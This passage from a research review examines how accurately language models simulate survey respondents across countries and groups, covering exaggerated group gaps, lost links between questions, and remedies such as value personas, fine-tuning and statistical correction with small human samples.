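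As a check, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't depend on how the answers are numbered. For Sonnet's single answers, the median V was 0.15 higher than for people's answers on the American items and 0.16 higher on the WVS. This measure has the same weakness, since with 99 people, seven political groups and a yes-or-no item, random answers would give an average V of about 0.24.

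The comparison between Sonnet and Haiku is more reliable than either model's index alone, because both simulated the same people and chance should raise their scores by similar amounts. Chen and colleagues could easily make a fair comparison with humans, since they have the real answers of the people they simulated and could calculate the human share from those instead of the full file.

### Picking the wrong group

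A company or a campaign might use simulated respondents to decide which group to target. To estimate how often that would go wrong, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups in the simulation with the real gap.

| Sonnet, single answers | GSS | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap, relative to the real one | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
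| Wrong group ranked highest | 50% | 72% |

Across the four models, the median simulated gap between groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one on the American items and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the WVS. In 28% of the WVS comparisons, Sonnet's groups differed by at least 25 points where the real groups differed by no more than 10. For Haiku and the larger Llama, this happened in up to 41% of comparisons. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than five points and Sonnet's differed by 74.

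A campaign that trusted these results could spend its money on people who are no more receptive than anyone else. But the figures probably overstate how much of the error comes from the model, because small samples also inflate gaps between groups. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across the seven political groups, a gap of 11 points. If the true share were 18% in every group and a researcher interviewed 14 people from each, the highest and lowest groups would still typically differ by about 28 points.

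Small samples of real people would also often rank the wrong group highest. If two groups had nearly equal opinions, a small sample would rank them in the wrong order almost half the time. With one or two people per country, many countries would tie for first place. The 50% and 72% figures therefore describe the risk of relying on about 100 simulated respondents, and a survey of 100 real respondents might not do much better. Simulating thousands of people would remove the error due to chance and show how much error comes from the model. A 74-point gap between education groups is unlikely to disappear in a larger simulation, unless some of those groups originally had only a handful of people.

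### How both findings can be true

A model can reduce the differences between groups and still make group membership explain more of the answers. It only has to reduce the variety inside groups even further. Suppose a group explains a share *s* of the variation among real people. If the model multiplies the spread between group averages by *b* and the spread inside groups by *w*, the new share is

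*b*²*s* / (*b*²*s* + *w*²(1 − *s*))

The table shows what happens when the true share is 10%.

| Spread between groups (*b*) | Spread inside groups (*w*) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in people) | 1 (as in people) | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.28 (Wang's ratio) | 0.59 (Wang's ratio) | 2.4% |

In the third row, the group averages are closer together than in real life, yet group membership explains three times as much of the variation. We would conclude from the averages that the model flattens differences between groups, but from Chen and colleagues' index that it exaggerates them.

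The last row shows that this can't fully reconcile the two studies. In Wang's data, the spread between countries shrank more than the spread within them. Where country should explain 10% of the variation, it would explain only about 2.4%, so the index would be negative. This calculation applies typical ratios to one imaginary item, and real items will differ, but the ratios are far enough apart to make the direction clear. The two studies therefore conflict on countries. The conflict doesn't extend to the American results on political views, because Wang's ratios only cover countries.

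### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the models differ in how much their answers vary at random. Random variation between runs made up 95% of the variation among Qwen's answers within a country, whereas Sonnet rarely changed its answer to a repeated prompt. This randomness spreads out the answers within every group, so group differences explain a smaller share of the total variation.

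The effect is large enough to reverse Wang's result. If he had run each of Qwen's prompts many times and averaged the answers for each simulated person, the random part would have disappeared, leaving 5% of the variance within countries. The ratio of 0.59 would have fallen to 0.59 × √0.05, or 0.13, while the differences between countries would have stayed about the same. A true country share of 10% would then have appeared as about 33%, and the same model would have seemed to exaggerate the influence of country.

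Model size fits this explanation. Wang's models are small, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has the lowest index in Chen and colleagues' study in every column with enough usable replies. Larger models may answer more consistently for a given profile, which would make their simulated groups more uniform. But this is an inference, because nobody has yet run a large model on Wang's European items and the two studies differ in other ways.

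The temperature setting can't explain why the two studies' results differ. Chen and colleagues used 1.0 and Wang used 0.7. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, so group membership should have explained less of the variation in Chen and colleagues' study than in Wang's.

The prompt format may have contributed. Most of Wang's scales didn't label their endpoints, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' WVS items. If a model sometimes takes 5 to mean strong agreement and sometimes strong disagreement, its average answers for a tolerant country and an intolerant one will both move towards the middle, and so closer together.

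Asking models for probabilities partly tests whether they exaggerate group differences only because they give everyone in a group the same answer. Probabilities can show disagreement within a group, which should lower the index. On the WVS, the larger Llama's index fell from 0.136 to 0.054, but Sonnet's hardly changed. Sonnet therefore seems to exaggerate differences between groups even when it can express uncertainty, unless small samples account for its whole index.

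### Differences in the wrong places

A simulation could make groups differ by the right amount on each survey question but lose the links between questions. For example, groups that attach more importance to religion may also be less accepting of divorce in the real data but not in the simulation.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such links. They used 193 WVS questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They tested two versions of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. One got a short persona prompt describing the group. The other, OpinionGPT, had extra training for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times for every group.

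Persona prompts produced too little variety, less than the plain model did, and often a whole group gave the same answer. OpinionGPT's answers were often more varied than real people's, so it overstated how much the members of a group disagree. It still came closer than the persona prompts to the real answer distributions in eight of the ten groups.

To measure the links, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered options. They then correlated the ten groups' averages for every pair of questions, which gave 15,225 correlations for the real groups and as many for the simulated ones. The score is the correlation between these two lists, where 1 means the model reproduces the pattern perfectly. They repeated the test with 12 broad topics in place of single questions.

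| Source of answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Real averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the real sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both versions did slightly better than shuffled data on pairs of questions, but neither came close to the real pattern. OpinionGPT had the better answer distributions but was worse at reproducing how opinions go together, so comparing distributions one question at a time would have favoured it.

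These scores describe groups, and a link between ten group averages may not hold among the people in those groups. The prompts were also very short. "A person that identifies as male" gives a model little information, and men's average opinions barely differ from women's on many questions. Resampling the 500 simulated answers hardly changed the low scores, so random error in those answers doesn't explain them. But a larger model with fuller profiles might do better.

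Fuller profiles did not solve the problem in the 2023 ChatGPT test, where they included each person's age, race, education, income, party and ideology. The political scientists ran regressions on the real answers and on ChatGPT's to estimate how each trait was related to the ratings. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore sometimes have concluded that a trait was linked to warmer feelings towards a group when it was actually linked to colder ones.

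The broadest test of such patterns is SSDataBench, which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, published in PNAS in May. They compared data from 15 models with seven real surveys, four of which follow the same people over time. The benchmark covers five kinds of pattern:

- how answers to a single question are distributed
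- how two characteristics, such as education and income, are related
- how well several characteristics together predict an outcome
- the order of events in people's lives, such as marriage and changes of job
- how the order of those events is related to people's backgrounds

Xie and colleagues found that models given only a few facts about a person tend to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that models answer from stereotypes, and the clustering that Kumagae and Kaneko found among people simulated by Llama-3.3-70B. If a group's members all belong to the same type, they barely differ from one another, so any difference between types looks decisive.

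Xie and colleagues argue that simulated data should be judged mainly by whether they reproduce patterns in the population. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a framework for checking such data, highlights their view that individual accuracy should not be the central test in studies of populations. SSDataBench can't establish whether models exaggerate differences between countries, because five of its seven surveys are American, one is Chinese and one is British.

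## Can prompts or training make the simulation more accurate and more even?

Adding a group's real survey answers to the prompt or the training data improves the simulation of that group more reliably than anything else researchers have tried. In prompts, such answers usually also narrow the gaps in accuracy between countries. Methods that use no survey answers, such as translating the questions, have smaller and less even effects. The most effective methods are therefore hardest to use in countries without a good survey, where they would be most valuable.

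### Asking in the respondent's language

Jian and colleagues tested whether asking questions in a group's own language works better than asking in English. They put their questions to eight models in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, using the official WVS translations. The test covered 27 countries where English or one of these languages is a main language.

Prompts in Arabic and Spanish made most models more accurate, and prompts in Chinese brought modest gains. But Arabic prompts made the Llama-3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, and Spanish prompts made Qwen2.5-3B less accurate for Spanish-speaking ones.

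Changing the prompt's language can greatly improve accuracy on a single item. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians choose security and 70% of Americans choose freedom. With an English prompt that named Jordan, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100%. In Arabic, it gave security 79.2%, which raised its accuracy on this item from 0.24 to 0.98. Jian and colleagues chose Jordan because its answers differ sharply from American ones, so this gain is far from typical.

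Durmus et al. and Wedgwood et al. found that changing the prompt's language made little difference. In their tests, the language was the only clue to the country, whereas the prompts of Jian et al. also named the country and described the group. Translating a prompt may help when it also includes such a description, but may not be enough on its own.

For Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, the gains were fairly balanced between languages, and accuracy across countries became more even or stayed about the same in evenness. For the other four models, the gains went mostly to certain languages, so accuracy improved more for some countries than for others. These four included ChatGLM3-6B, which had the most even accuracy across countries with English prompts.

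### Adding a group's other answers

Another kind of prompt includes the group's answers to three other questions. One such prompt, for simulating Ethiopians aged 18 to 24 at a particular income level, gives them a 62.5% chance of calling friends very important and a 100% chance of saying the same about religion and work. The model then has to answer how important family is to them.

Jian and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the three questions. The simplest picks questions that share words with the target question. The table compares this method with the plain prompt in all 59 countries. A lower equality index means accuracy is more even.

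| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with answers | Index, plain | Index, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.768 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.711 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.710 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
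| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.608 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.594 | 0.053 | 0.034 |

Accuracy became more even across countries in all nine models, but for different reasons. The published gaps and ratios between the best and worst countries show that GLM-4-9B's accuracy in its worst country rose from about 0.66 to 0.71, while accuracy in its best country hardly changed. Llama-2-7B became more even only because accuracy in its best country fell from about 0.69 to 0.65, while accuracy in its worst stayed at about 0.58.

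The choice of questions also affects how even the accuracy is. In one method, the model first writes a few thoughts about the target item and then searches for related questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the index from 0.045 to 0.072, making accuracy much less even. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model's own thoughts can lead the search to questions that confirm its bias.

The results on ISSP data were similar. Choosing questions by shared words raised the nine models' average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648 and lowered their average index from 0.040 to 0.024.

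Some of the gain may come from who the survey happened to reach in the smaller groups. If it reached unusually religious members of a group, both the answers in the prompt and the answer to be predicted will reflect that. Giving the same three answers to a simple statistical predictor would be a fair test of what the language model contributes.

### Personas built from measured values

Demographics only weakly predict what people think, and in Wang's European test, adding them to the country's name helped little. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues used people's values instead in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). They took WVS respondents' answers to the items behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular and from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. A language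 model turned each answer into a short description of the value behind it, and these descriptions together formed a persona. To simulate Moldova, the researchers drew personas from Moldovan respondents and averaged the model's predictions over them.

The test used WVS items that had not gone into the personas, and the models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It covered Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom. Most of these places lie at the edges of the map, where a model that defaults to Western values should do badly.

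In most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answers better than a demographic persona or the country's name. The largest improvements came in countries that models otherwise simulate badly, such as Ghana, so the gap between countries narrowed. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest further difference. Descriptions in words also worked better than a list of the person's answers.

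However, the map's items concern religion, authority, family and politics, and the test items include religious values and ethical norms. Describing someone as devout gives the model much of what it needs to predict their other religious views. The advantage might be smaller on subjects such as work or health care.

### Restoring the lost variety

Value personas increased the variety of the simulated answers but still left it well below that of people. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also shifts their average. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor that moves the average back. If the model gives option *k* the probability *p*ₖ, and *r*ₖ is the option's number on the scale, the corrected probability is proportional to

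*p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(β*r*ₖ)

Here *T* is the temperature, and β is the value that restores the original average. The table gives an invented example with *T* = 2, for which β is about 0.28.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 1% | 1% | 9% | 64% | 25% | 4.11 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.6% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 44.4% | 27.8% | 3.83 |
| Full correction | 2.4% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 44.7% | 37.1% | 4.11 |

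The correction increases the standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.91 points without changing the average, so any error in the average remains. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each item using people's answers to all the other items, which brought the variety of the simulated answers much closer to that of people's answers.

### Training on other countries' answers

Instead of putting survey results in the prompt, researchers can train a model on them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven models in this way, which means that they continued a finished model's training on a small, specialised data set. Each example paired a country and a WVS question with the shares of people who chose each option. Training reduced the quantity

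Σ *P*(people) × log(*P*(people) / *P*(model))

summed over the options. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when the model gives very little probability to an option that many people choose.

The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. Cao and colleagues held back all eight African countries in the WVS, 11 countries with medium GDP (two of them also African), and the questions on certain topics. The table shows one minus the JS divergence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the last column, the prompt names a randomly chosen wrong country.

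| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |

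New countries were an easier test than new questions, since the model had been trained on dozens of other countries' answers to the same questions. On new questions, it did no better for the countries in its training data than for the others. In countries left out of training, however, the three Qwen models in the study scored about as well on new questions as on those used in training.

Most of the improvement from training did not depend on which country the prompt named. For African countries, the model kept about three-quarters of its gain on familiar questions and more than four-fifths on new ones when the prompt named the wrong country. Training mainly improved the model's estimate of how people in general spread their answers over the options.

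That also explains why the predictions for different countries remained too similar. Training slightly increased the differences between countries in the base version of Llama-3-8B but reduced them in the version already trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose a lot in both, but researchers comparing countries would still underestimate the differences.

The training carried over to a different survey. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the instruction-following Llama picked the most common answer in 57% of cases for the medium-GDP countries, up from 45%. Cao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning generally beat a simple nearest-neighbour method, which predicts answers from similar cases.

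### Training without survey answers

If models simulate some countries badly because they were trained on too little text in the local language, training them on more of it should help. Jian and colleagues tested this with public versions of Llama-2-7B that had received extra training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy improved slightly for all six languages. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6% of the original score, with accuracy rising 3.4% for Morocco and falling 1.2% for Jordan. Extra training in Arabic evidently doesn't improve the simulation equally for all Arabic-speaking countries.

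Jian and colleagues also tried preference training, which uses pairs of replies to train a model to produce the kind a judge preferred. They used two training methods, with labels from either people or a GPT model. The training mostly made the results worse. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579, and became less even in all four versions. Accuracy with human labels was at least as high as with GPT labels in nine of ten comparisons, but human labels didn't reliably make it more even. These results are unsurprising, because a judge's choice between two replies doesn't show how common an opinion is in a country such as Iraq.

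### Training on the survey itself

The largest reported gains come from models trained on part of a survey and scored on the rest. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that covers interviews as well as questionnaires, and trained three small models for it, called SurveyLM. The models were first trained on about 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 survey records, including some from the ESS. They were then trained on the surveys used to test them: the American GSS, a Chinese household survey and a new questionnaire with 1,679 respondents.

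| Individual accuracy | GSS | Chinese household survey | New questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 25.3% | 52.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 51.5% | 67.2% | 55.5% |

Some of the gain probably comes from better-formatted replies. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.6% on the GSS, far below chance, which suggests that most of its replies were unusable.

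Nearly all the remaining gain came from the second stage. On the new questionnaire, the three models scored 55–56% after both stages, 53–55% without the first and 34–36% without the second. Training on a large collection of other surveys and interviews was therefore a poor substitute for training on answers to the survey in question. The demographic lookup has no unfair advantage over a model trained on those answers, so it would be the natural comparison, but the published results compare SurveyLM only with other language models.

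Lin and colleagues also report larger gains for rural residents, people over 75, the self-employed and people on low or middle incomes, which narrowed the gaps between them and better-off groups. This result comes from a different task, in which the models predicted whether an interviewed person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative. The data set has only 161 interviews, so some of these groups must be very small.

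A small pilot survey may be enough for useful training. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They trained Qwen3-8B on data from 74 of these people and tested it on the rest. To measure how well each person told true claims from false ones, they subtracted the person's average rating of the false claims from their average rating of the true ones.

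The best version chose among fixed answers instead of writing them as text. Its results correlated at 0.37 with people's real scores, so it accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people. Prompting without training reached 0.31 when the model rated one claim at a time and 0.12 when it rated all 36 at once. A trained version that wrote its answers as text reached only 0.17.

The trained model was also much less reliable for conservatives. Choi and colleagues compared how 12 characteristics, such as education and trust in intuition, were related to people's scores in the real and simulated data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The test included only 215 conservatives, so the true figure for conservatives could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. A representative pilot of 74 people would have included about 11 conservatives,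 too few to teach a model much about how they differ from each other.

### Correcting the estimate

With a small human sample, researchers can also leave the model alone and correct its result. Suppose 100 people give an average answer of 3.2, and the model predicted 2.8 for the same people. It is 0.4 too low. If its average prediction for 10,000 other people is 2.9, the corrected estimate is 3.3. In general, the estimate is

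λ × (model's average for everyone else) + (average of *y* − λ*ŷ* over the human sample)

where *y* is a person's real answer and *ŷ* the model's prediction for that person. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses it fully as in the example.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of prompting or training the models gave averages off by 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and the best λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

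Most of the precision came from the 100 people surveyed. Averaged over the three questions, adding the model improved precision about as much as enlarging the human sample by 1% to 7%, or at most seven people. Krsteski and colleagues still recommend using most of a limited human sample for correction rather than training.

The correction also fixes only averages. When Choi and colleagues applied it to their survey, it helped most where the model had been furthest off and sometimes made good estimates slightly worse. It can't work properly on a model trained on the same people's answers, because a model that has memorised those answers will seem to make no errors.

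### What the tests held back

A remedy is most useful if it works for questions and countries without survey data, but few of the tests covered both.

| Remedy | Real answers it uses | New questions | New countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's other answers | The same group's | Yes | No |
| Value personas | The same country's | Yes | No |
| Training on country distributions | Other countries' | Yes | Yes |
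| SurveyLM | The same survey's | Not in the main results | No |
| Training on a pilot | The same survey's | No | No |

Only Cao and colleagues tested countries from which the model had received no answers, and their method left the predicted differences between countries too small. The two prompting methods narrowed the gaps but need a survey in each target country, so they suit a researcher who wants to add a question to an existing survey better than one who has no survey.

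### Do better general models help?

The best evidence that more capable models simulate people better comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 data sets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested 45 models on how people's answers were distributed. The score compares the model with a guess that gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

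The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. If people split 80–20, an even split is 30 points away. A model that predicts 70–30 is 10 points away and scores 67, while one that predicts 40–60 scores below zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance over the whole data set, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly.

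Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the highest score, 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude scored 67 on the American OpinionQA, 48 on an African survey, 44 on the ESS, 42 on the ISSP and 20 on a Latin American survey. The questions differ between surveys, so these scores can't be used to rank the regions.

Scores rose steadily with size within each family of models. Across eight models, they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics, though eight models is a small sample. Extra reasoning before the answer again made little difference. Even the five best models all scored lower when they had to simulate a specific group, by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious people are and about 1 point for women or men. Hu and colleagues had picked questions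 on which groups differ a lot, so the loss on typical questions should be smaller.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, has opposite effects on different items. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after it and sorted the questions by how much people disagree. Their measure, normalised entropy, runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when all options are equally popular:

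−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i* and *n* is the number of options. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and turned into a loss at about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no item is a split of 76–24. On the Sunday-shopping item, where people split 60–40, tuning would typically do harm.

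Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model is trained to predict everything people write, so it learns to cover the full range. Later training rewards the replies that people prefer, and a model can do well by concentrating on one of them. The size of the effect is less certain, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

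That choice may also explain why other studies found no benefit from size. Jian and colleagues found Llama-3-70B no more accurate than Llama-3-8B, but they read token probabilities from both. In Hu and colleagues' checks, tuned models did much better when they stated percentages. A large tuned model may therefore have learned more about a population than can be read from its first-token probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cao and colleagues trained their models' token probabilities to match people's answers and still found no clear gain from size. After training, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.826 and the 32-billion one 0.822.

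Tests on newer models suggest that capability matters more when the prompt includes specific details. Abels and colleagues found no clear effect of model size when the prompt gave only a country's name, even with models as recent as GPT-5.4, but larger models tended to do better when the prompt described a person's background or values.
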